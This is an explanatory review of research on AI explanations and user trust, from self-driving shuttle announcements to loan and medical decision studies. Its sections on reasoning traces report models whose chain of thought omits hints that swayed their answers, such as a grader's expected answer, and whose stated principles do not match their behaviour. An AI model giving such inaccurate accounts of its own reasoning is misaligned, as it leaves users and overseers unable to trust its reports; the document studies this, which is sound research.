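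Simulators probably also overstate how much attention people pay to explanations. Omeiza and colleagues told participants in advance that the car would explain its decisions, and asked them to press a button if anything confused them. A commuter who takes the shuttle every day gets no such instructions and may be looking at her phone. Researchers would have to follow regular passengers over time to learn whether they notice the announcements after a month of rides, and none of these studies did.

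## Do language models that explain themselves solve the problem?

The shuttle's announcements are fixed sentences, so a passenger who finds one puzzling can't ask about it. If the operator connected a language model to the shuttle's log, she could ask it why the shuttle stopped instead of slowing down, and her question would show what she had expected. If she objected that she saw no children, the model could reply that the shuttle had only looked up the school on its map. It could also answer in her own language and skip what she already knows. The explainer in the search model of Truong and colleagues has to guess where to start, but the language model could use her replies.

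When a system records its reasons in a log, an engineer can check every reply against it. A language model that explains its own answers has no such log. Its explanation is more text from the same network that produced the answer, and it may describe how the model reached that answer or only how a person might have reached it.

Many newer models, called reasoning models, write out their working, known as a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace may leave out something that affected the answer, even though it looks like a log. The product may also display only part of the trace, and readers may misjudge what they see.

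### Hints missing from the reasoning

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning traces include what influenced a model's answer. They gave a model a multiple-choice question, then the same question with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switched to that answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and a faithful trace would mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), describes 25% as a low for some types of hint, not an overall rate. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length did not indicate that it was complete.

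Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. On average 69.7% did, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of a model explained little of the difference. The type of hint mattered more:

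| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to compare.)

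DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost double its earlier score, but these results don't show that traces have become more faithful since 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

The scores also depend on how the traces are judged. A second method searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. It put the overall rate at 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude was the judge. The professor rates probably differ because nearly every trace mentioned the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A user who reads that a professor favours C, followed by a derivation of C, can't tell which of the two determined the model's answer.

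Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may have happened by chance, and in those cases the trace would have had no influence from the hint to disclose. Even a trace that mentions the hint may leave out other influences on the answer.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

An explanation that omits something may still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict its next one. They asked 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. Five other language models then predicted what each model would say about a similar case, usually with one or two facts changed. They did this with and without the explanation. The score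 is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 80% to 85% correct, for example, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. Explanations from all 18 models improved predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

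However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

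People seem to gain much less from a language model's explanations than other language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They then saw GPT-4's explanation and predicted again.

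| | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Hong and Roth describe this as an improvement for both people and models. For people, the improvement was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and a second look at the question might have helped as much. Confidence rose much more. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the answer. One read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers to more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

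Two language models that did the same task improved by about 15 and 31 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the language models were given explanations from three models, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. Still, as in Treviso and Martins's explanation game, testing explanations on programs can badly overestimate how much people get from them.

### Surprising behaviour in real conversations

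In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to real users' requests, which are less tidy tests than planted hints and tables of patients. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short function that produces random numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, giving it as 2 to 9, for example. The inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

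Karvonen and colleagues had an AI investigator run thousands of experiments, changing the request to a language model and measuring whether its behaviour changed. They then asked a second AI to predict which changes would alter the behaviour. They gave it either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools that describe a network's internal values in words. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the request and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that this part of the request caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where it did.

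An ordinary user is unlikely to do better with the same access. This is unusually direct evidence that people can inspect a system's workings without learning what would have changed its output, although other tools, or better versions of these, might succeed.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how changes to a request would affect their own answers. The models improved considerably, but only to about the level of a stronger outside model that read the same conversation. A different model trained on the same data did equally well. This counts against Mayne and colleagues' conclusion that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. However, the two studies tested different things. Mayne and colleagues compared ordinary models' explanations of routine judgements, while Karvonen and colleagues compared specially trained models' yes/no predictions about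 behaviour chosen for being unexpected.

When models were trained to write fuller explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific, confident statements about what would change the model's behaviour, and many of these were false. A user cannot easily tell the false statements from the true ones, since both are written with the same confidence.

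### What reaches the screen

Many products don't show users the trace. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it. A summary is easier to read, but it may drop facts that the trace included, and it can't reliably restore facts that the trace omitted.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* provides the closest measurement of this second loss by comparing traces with final answers. Young took 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched the trace and the final answer in each for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

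| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

So in more than half the cases, someone who read only the answer would have missed the trace's reference to the hint. The models varied widely, with the words appearing only in the trace in 19.6% of cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave 819 hinted answers, and none contained any of the words.

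These figures probably overstate how much the answers concealed. The models were told to select one answer, not to justify it, and a reply that is little more than a letter leaves out all the reasoning, including any mention of the hint. Traces are also much longer than answers, and some of the search words, such as "source" and "pattern", could easily appear in a long text for unrelated reasons. A final answer also differs from a summary that a company writes for its users. A proper test of product summaries would compare each one with its full trace, which outsiders can't do if the company withholds the trace.

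### Persuading people who cannot check

To find out how readers respond, Palod and colleagues showed 125 high-school graduates DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged whether eight answers were correct (four were) and received $3, plus $0.25 for every correct judgement.

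The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. The first group saw only the answer. The second saw the answer and R1's full trace, and the third saw the answer and another model's summary of the trace. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, which a different model had written afterwards, and the fifth saw arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
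|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. Their figures are more favourable to traces than this conclusion suggests. People who saw the trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, but accepted correct ones more often. The gap between the two rates, which shows how well people distinguished right from wrong answers, was as wide with the trace as with two-sided arguments.

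The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, and between 40.9% and 43.9% for the others. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, by about four percentage points. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgements, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Even in the best conditions, participants judged only 60.4% of the answers correctly (guessing would have given 50%). They also had money at stake and an AI that was wrong half the time, so users of a more reliable product would probably be less alert.

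The strongest evidence of a problem is that participants found the text least connected with R1's reasoning the most informative about it. When asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided arguments came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer.

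Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Yet their judgements were right more often when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%) than when they found it helpful (55.8%). A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, because wrong answers often came with traces that people found unhelpful. If so, a summary that removes the confusion could also remove the warning.

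Experienced users can also respond to the wrong features of an explanation. In the trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel*, coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question were signs that an AI's answer was correct. The players, who had competed for three years on average, were swayed more by quotations and by superficial similarity to the question.

### Longer explanations and confidence

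Length can persuade people too. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 301 participants in total. Each person read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long out of date.

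In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' normal explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, a probability calculated from the network's output that users don't normally see. They took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one was given the higher probability. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored about 75% to 78%, but the participants' estimates scored only about 59% to 60%. The explanations conveyed little of the useful information in the models' calculations about which answers to doubt.

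The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. Some were long, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others were short, at 24 to 34 words. The rest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with no reasons, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the single sentence, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

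Wording did affect people's confidence, which fell when the model said "I am not sure" and rose when it said "I am sure." The researchers then kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved calibration more than long explanations did. However, this was a reanalysis of existing responses, and people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate.

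### When felt understanding produces trust

Language models can also explain other AI systems. In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote descriptions of charts that explain a model's predictions. Participants felt that they understood more, and their trust in the predictions was 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the rise in trust went together with the rise in felt understanding. On average, the descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.351 points. For each extra point that someone's understanding rating rose, their trust rating tended to rise by 0.682 points. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

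0.351 × 0.682 = 0.239

Trust rose by a total of 0.255 points in this analysis. Felt understanding accounted for nearly all of that rise, and the remaining 0.016 points were indistinguishable from zero.

This result is based on how strongly participants agreed with "I understand how the model works" and a similar statement about trusting the prediction, not on a test of their understanding. The researchers also did not vary understanding independently of the descriptions. Participants who were impressed by the text might have given both statements higher ratings, which would produce the same figures. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may have created only an illusion of understanding.

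Two details make that possibility hard to dismiss. First, the descriptions had six parts, yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages that included them, a difference that could be due to chance. Second, the researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to mention improvements in accuracy where the original studies reported them. The description of a chart for finding faulty circuit boards ended with the finding that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the system works. People's feeling of understanding rose more for this chart than for any of the other six.

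The study can't show that trust became better calibrated either, because the researchers did not compare people's trust in correct predictions with their trust in wrong ones.

### Easier to ask, harder to check

Language models clearly improve the wording of an explanation. A user can ask for a definition, a shorter version or a different comparison, which a fixed announcement doesn't allow. The models can also improve the selection of facts, because the user chooses the question. It is much less certain that people then understand the system better, since the largest and most consistent gains have been in their confidence and their sense that they understand.

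Users have more difficulty checking whether an explanation is true when a language model writes it. The model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, so a user's acceptance of an explanation is weak evidence of its quality. To verify an explanation of a chart, a user has to check that the chart accurately describes the underlying model and that the text accurately describes the chart.

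Users can test a stated reason by changing it and asking again, as Karvonen and colleagues did with the names "max" and "min". But the same request can produce different answers, so one retry proves little. The researchers used 30 attempts for each version, and a full investigation cost them about $1 to $2. Someone also has to think of the right thing to change. If a professor's opinion decided the answer and the explanation doesn't mention it, the user has no reason to try the question without that opinion.

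## What helps explanations reach users?

Researchers have tried to fix problems at most of the steps between an open system and an explanation that users accept. The best-supported remedies make users do some of the work, such as reaching their own decision before they see the AI's advice or checking its answer step by step. When showing less detail at first or adding links to sources had any effect, it was mostly on how people rated the system. In one large experiment, people who could chat with an AI about its advice followed that advice more often when it was wrong.

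### A short account first, more on request

Too much information can stop users from taking in an explanation. Progressive disclosure is meant to prevent this by giving a short explanation first and more detail only if the user asks. A self-driving shuttle, for example, could announce "Stopping: wet night, school nearby", and a passenger could press a button to see the braking rule, then press again for the log entry.

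Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, arrived at this idea after testing a program that estimates how positive or negative a piece of writing is by adding up a weight for each word. In their first study, 74 people tried two versions. One showed only an overall rating on a meter, and the other also coloured each word by its weight. Before using them, people expected the coloured version to be more accurate. Afterwards, they split 37 to 37 over which version they would rather use again. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions.

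Hiding the details also misled some people about how the program worked. About a quarter of those who preferred the plain meter thought it considered their text as a whole, but both versions added up the same word weights. One user of the coloured version noticed that the program treated "isolated" as unimportant, although that word expressed the most negative thought in the text. The plain meter would have hidden this mistake. A short first explanation may therefore make users' trust less well calibrated unless they ask for more detail.

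In a second study, Springer and Whittaker interviewed students, some of whom saw the colours only after pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One student wanted to press it again to find out why the program worked as it did. This led the researchers to propose giving the explanation in layers: a sentence about the method, then the few most important words, then the rest. They did not test this design.

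Anik and Bunt tested progressive disclosure in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (2026), with 32 people who read about the data behind several AI systems. The explanations were short or detailed, and people either saw everything at once or opened the parts they wanted. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce mental effort or meaningfully affect trust or people's sense of understanding. It only made people feel that they had learned more. People preferred the detailed explanations, although these took more effort. In a later commentary, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), Anik and Bunt warn that the detail may have made people overestimate their understanding.

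When users have to ask for explanations, some never do. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), six users of a tutoring program opened none of its explanations, either because its hints seemed clear enough or because they didn't want explanations. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes the design of an interface that warns people about manipulative chatbots. People engaged less with warnings that took more effort to reach, so the designers kept one warning that everyone had to see and made the rest optional. The shuttle should likewise play its first sentence without being asked.

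A program can also choose when to show its explanations, so users don't have to ask for them. *Less or More* (2025), a study of AI recommendations on very small devices, found that this did not significantly reduce people's understanding. But these users were less satisfied with the recommendations than people who always saw the explanations.

### Telling users only what they are missing

An explainer can also keep an explanation short by working out what the user doesn't know. In robotics, one way to do this is called model reconciliation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from two models: the one the robot plans with, and the user's idea of that model. The robot's plan looks wrong to the user if her model contains a better one. An explanation is a set of corrections to her model, after which

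cost of the robot's plan = cost of the best available plan

Both costs are calculated using her corrected model. "Cost" means whatever the robot tries to minimise, such as time or risk. Listing every difference between the two models always meets this condition, but the list may be long. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that meets the condition.

Suppose the shuttle has stopped on a wet night, and the passenger knows that it brakes for people but has never heard of the rule about schools. The explainer compares the shuttle's model with its estimate of hers:

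| In the shuttle's model | Does she know? | Needed to explain this stop? |
|---|---|---|
| It brakes for people ahead | Yes | No |
| The road is wet and it is night | Yes, she can see this | No |
| It brakes near schools on wet nights | No | Yes |
| There is a school round the corner | No | Yes |
| It slows down on the bridge | No | No |

The explanation is "There is a school round the corner, and the shuttle stops near schools on wet nights." It leaves out the bridge because knowing about it would not make this stop look more sensible.

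If the explainer wrongly assumes that the passenger knows about the school, it will mention only the rule. She will look out of the window, see no school, and still think the shuttle has made a mistake. If it wrongly assumes that she doesn't know that the shuttle brakes for people, it will add a sentence she doesn't need. That is usually a smaller problem, though too many extra sentences could make her miss the one that matters.

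The method can leave her with a false belief even if the estimate is perfect. Suppose she thinks the shuttle stops whenever the road is wet. The stop then looks right to her, so the smallest set of corrections is empty and the explainer gives no explanation. She will be surprised the next time the shuttle keeps going in the rain. Model reconciliation requires only that an action look reasonable to her, not that she understand the rule behind it.

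Chakraborti and colleagues first tested whether people explain in this way. Twenty-two participants each explained 12 routes through a disaster site by marking corrections on an imaginary teammate's outdated map. The researchers asked ten participants to use as little information as possible, and most of these explanations gave the smallest complete set of corrections. The other twelve had no such limit and mostly gave every difference. Many also added written notes, and participants were less sure that the corrections were sufficient than that they were necessary. The experiment supports the method as a description of how people select facts, but it did not measure what a recipient would have understood.

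The researchers also knew exactly what was on the teammate's map. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) points out that taking such knowledge for granted can lead to wrong assumptions and worse explanations. In one solution it describes, Sreedharan and colleagues prepare for several possible users and find corrections that work for all of them. This suits a shuttle full of passengers, some of whom know the town. The announcement would mention the school for those who don't.

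Another solution is to infer from a user's questions what she is missing. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model for this, because it would be too cumbersome for people to describe everything they believe about a robot.

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what people expect, even if another plan would be better. For the shuttle, that would mean driving past the school at normal speed.

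### Letting users ask questions

Dialogue should help users understand, because their questions show the explainer what they are missing. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people who judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups:

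- The first group saw only the AI's suggestion.
- The second also had a dashboard with five types of explanation, such as the importance of each fact and the smallest change that would reverse the suggestion.
- The third got the same explanations from a chatbot that offered a choice of set questions.
- The fourth used a version of this chatbot that also referred to the three facts each participant had considered most important.
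- The fifth could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which drew on the same five types of explanation.

| Group | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
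| Set questions | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Set questions about their own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

All four types of explanation made people significantly more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one, and the GPT-4 chatbot did so significantly more than the dashboard. Only the chatbot with set questions made people significantly more likely to switch to the AI's answer when the AI was right. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group matched the AI's 70%. People who used the GPT-4 chatbot spent almost three times as long in the study as people who saw no explanation, but were about as accurate.

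The experiment doesn't support the abstract's claim that the conversational interface can bring better understanding than the dashboard, because the test of this hypothesis found no significant difference. The researchers also compared the facts that participants considered most important with the facts that had most influenced the AI. On this measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three groups with explanations. The dashboard and both chatbots with set questions made the AI seem more understandable and predictable than the suggestion alone did, but did not differ from one another.

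He and colleagues suspect that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. People who rated their understanding higher tended to rely too much on the AI, although the correlation doesn't show which caused the other. The results for wrong advice are also imprecise, because each person saw only three wrong suggestions. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan, and newer language models may do better. But a better model's answers would have to show users when the AI's suggestion is doubtful, and this chatbot's fluent answers apparently made doubtful suggestions more convincing.

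### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach, which Buçinca and colleagues (2021) call cognitive forcing, makes users think before they accept an AI's answer. For example, users may have to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. In their experiment, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so choosing a design by user ratings would have favored a less effective one.

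In the loan experiment, every participant decided alone first, yet those who then saw explanations still gave up many correct answers. This means a persuasive explanation can undo much of the benefit of an independent first answer. The finding doesn't contradict the 2021 result, because He and colleagues had no group that saw the advice immediately, and such a group might have done even worse.

The fourth group in that experiment received a gentler form of cognitive forcing, in which the chatbot reminded people of the facts they had relied on and told them how those facts figured in the AI's explanation. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, this made no significant difference to trust or to how well people chose when to follow the AI. Perhaps a reminder is too easy to ignore, unlike a step that requires an answer.

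Cognitive forcing suits people whose job is to make decisions, such as loan officers and doctors. It is less useful to the shuttle's passenger, who learns of the decision to brake only after it is made.

### Stating the system's limits

Telling people when a system is likely to fail should help them decide which of its outputs to accept. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, by Alfio Ventura and colleagues, tested this with 418 people in the UK. Each person looked at 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with an AI's estimate of how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for the reliability of that estimate, and an image highlighting the areas that most influenced it. Participants then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy.

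The researchers varied the introduction. One group saw no example predictions, and three others saw two examples each: both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's output. The researchers had registered two hypotheses in advance:

1. Trust would be best calibrated in the group that learned about this weakness.
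2. Calibration would improve as people saw more cases.

They consider the first hypothesis partly confirmed. They measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six measures of the AI's performance. After they adjusted for differences such as people's general tendency to trust AI, the group that learned about the weakness differed from the group without examples on three of the six measures for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. The differences were inconsistent, and a general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no reliable effect.

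The second hypothesis failed, which is not surprising. The researchers did not tell participants the correct diagnoses, so a layperson had little chance of discovering which predictions were wrong. People who use a system for months and find out how its predictions turn out might learn more.

Ventura and colleagues also report that the particular cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. On average, which of the five sets of pictures people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, while the introduction added about 3%. Some of this gap probably comes from how they measured calibration. Most of the performance measures depended on the set, so two people with identical trust could get different calibration scores just because the AI did better on one person's pictures. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation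 and the introduction another 5.4%.

The study measured ratings, so it can't show whether anyone would have made a better decision. Some evidence suggests that warnings can change behaviour. He and colleagues cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a tutorial about an AI system's limitations reduced overreliance.

Users can be warned about an explanation's limits. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) gives the example of telling them that a high glucose level may be the most important factor for one patient but not for every patient. It argues that such warnings may not be enough, because nobody can list everything an explanation leaves out, and users have to understand the warning and know how to apply it.

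### Making the answer easy to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations improve people's decisions mainly when they make it easier to verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI gives a route out of a maze, a line drawn through the maze lets anyone check the route at a glance, without needing to know how the AI found it.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) used maze tasks to test whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how much people rely on it. In both medium and hard tasks, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation highlighted the route than when it described the route in words. The written directions could contain the same information, but following them through a maze takes much more work.

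*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect among 125 people who looked for mistakes in AI solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read each solution as ordinary text. The others saw the same steps in one of three interactive formats, with matching colours for each quantity and a summary of the problem alongside.

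| Format | Errors detected | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

This is stronger evidence than a rating, because participants had to find the mistake. The better formats also saved them time. However, 450 of the 500 solutions in the researchers' collection contained a deliberate error, so the experiment does little to show whether the formats would make people reject correct solutions. Participants also knew to look for mistakes, whereas most users of a homework assistant are probably looking for the answer.

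People won't necessarily check an AI system's statements just because they can. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated a chatbot's statements about data as more accurate, and the chatbot as more reliable, when the statements came with citations or the code behind them. The citations and code worked as intended if people gave higher ratings because they had checked the statements. But if people were merely reassured by seeing them, a chatbot could gain the same trust by attaching citations or code to false statements.

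A user can check an answer only if she has information that would reveal an error. A maze or an arithmetic problem contains everything she needs. But nobody can verify a prediction that a borrower will miss a payment until the payment is due, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody ever can. The bail predictions in the experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani had the same problem. Experts can still verify such a system's overall record, as Afroogh and colleagues recommend, but that doesn't establish whether its prediction about a particular borrower is right.

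Checking an answer also doesn't reveal how the system reached it. A student who confirms that a solution is correct needs nothing more. But CK, the customer who was refused a phone contract in Austria, needed to know which of her data had counted against her, and she could have learned that only from a faithful explanation.

### Asking users to explain it back

A doctor who uses teach-back asks the patient to repeat the advice in her own words, then explains again whatever she misunderstood. The shuttle's explainer could similarly ask the passenger what the shuttle would do at the same spot on a wet afternoon. If she says it would stop, she has missed the condition about darkness, and the explainer can correct that. The explainer in the search model of Truong and colleagues never gets such clear evidence of what the user knows.

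Earlier experiments offer indirect evidence about how teach-back might work with AI. In the loan study by Chromik and colleagues, people became less sure that they understood the model when they saw their test results, but writing an account of the model had no significant effect on their confidence. Restating an explanation may therefore achieve little unless someone tells the user what she got wrong. Even feedback may not be enough, since some participants in the study by Baer and colleagues still predicted poorly after practising with it. But neither experiment included the second half of teach-back, in which the explainer tries again in a different way.

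Teach-back takes time and can feel like an exam. A passenger on her way home is unlikely to put up with it, but the shuttle's operator could use it to train the staff who answer passengers' questions.
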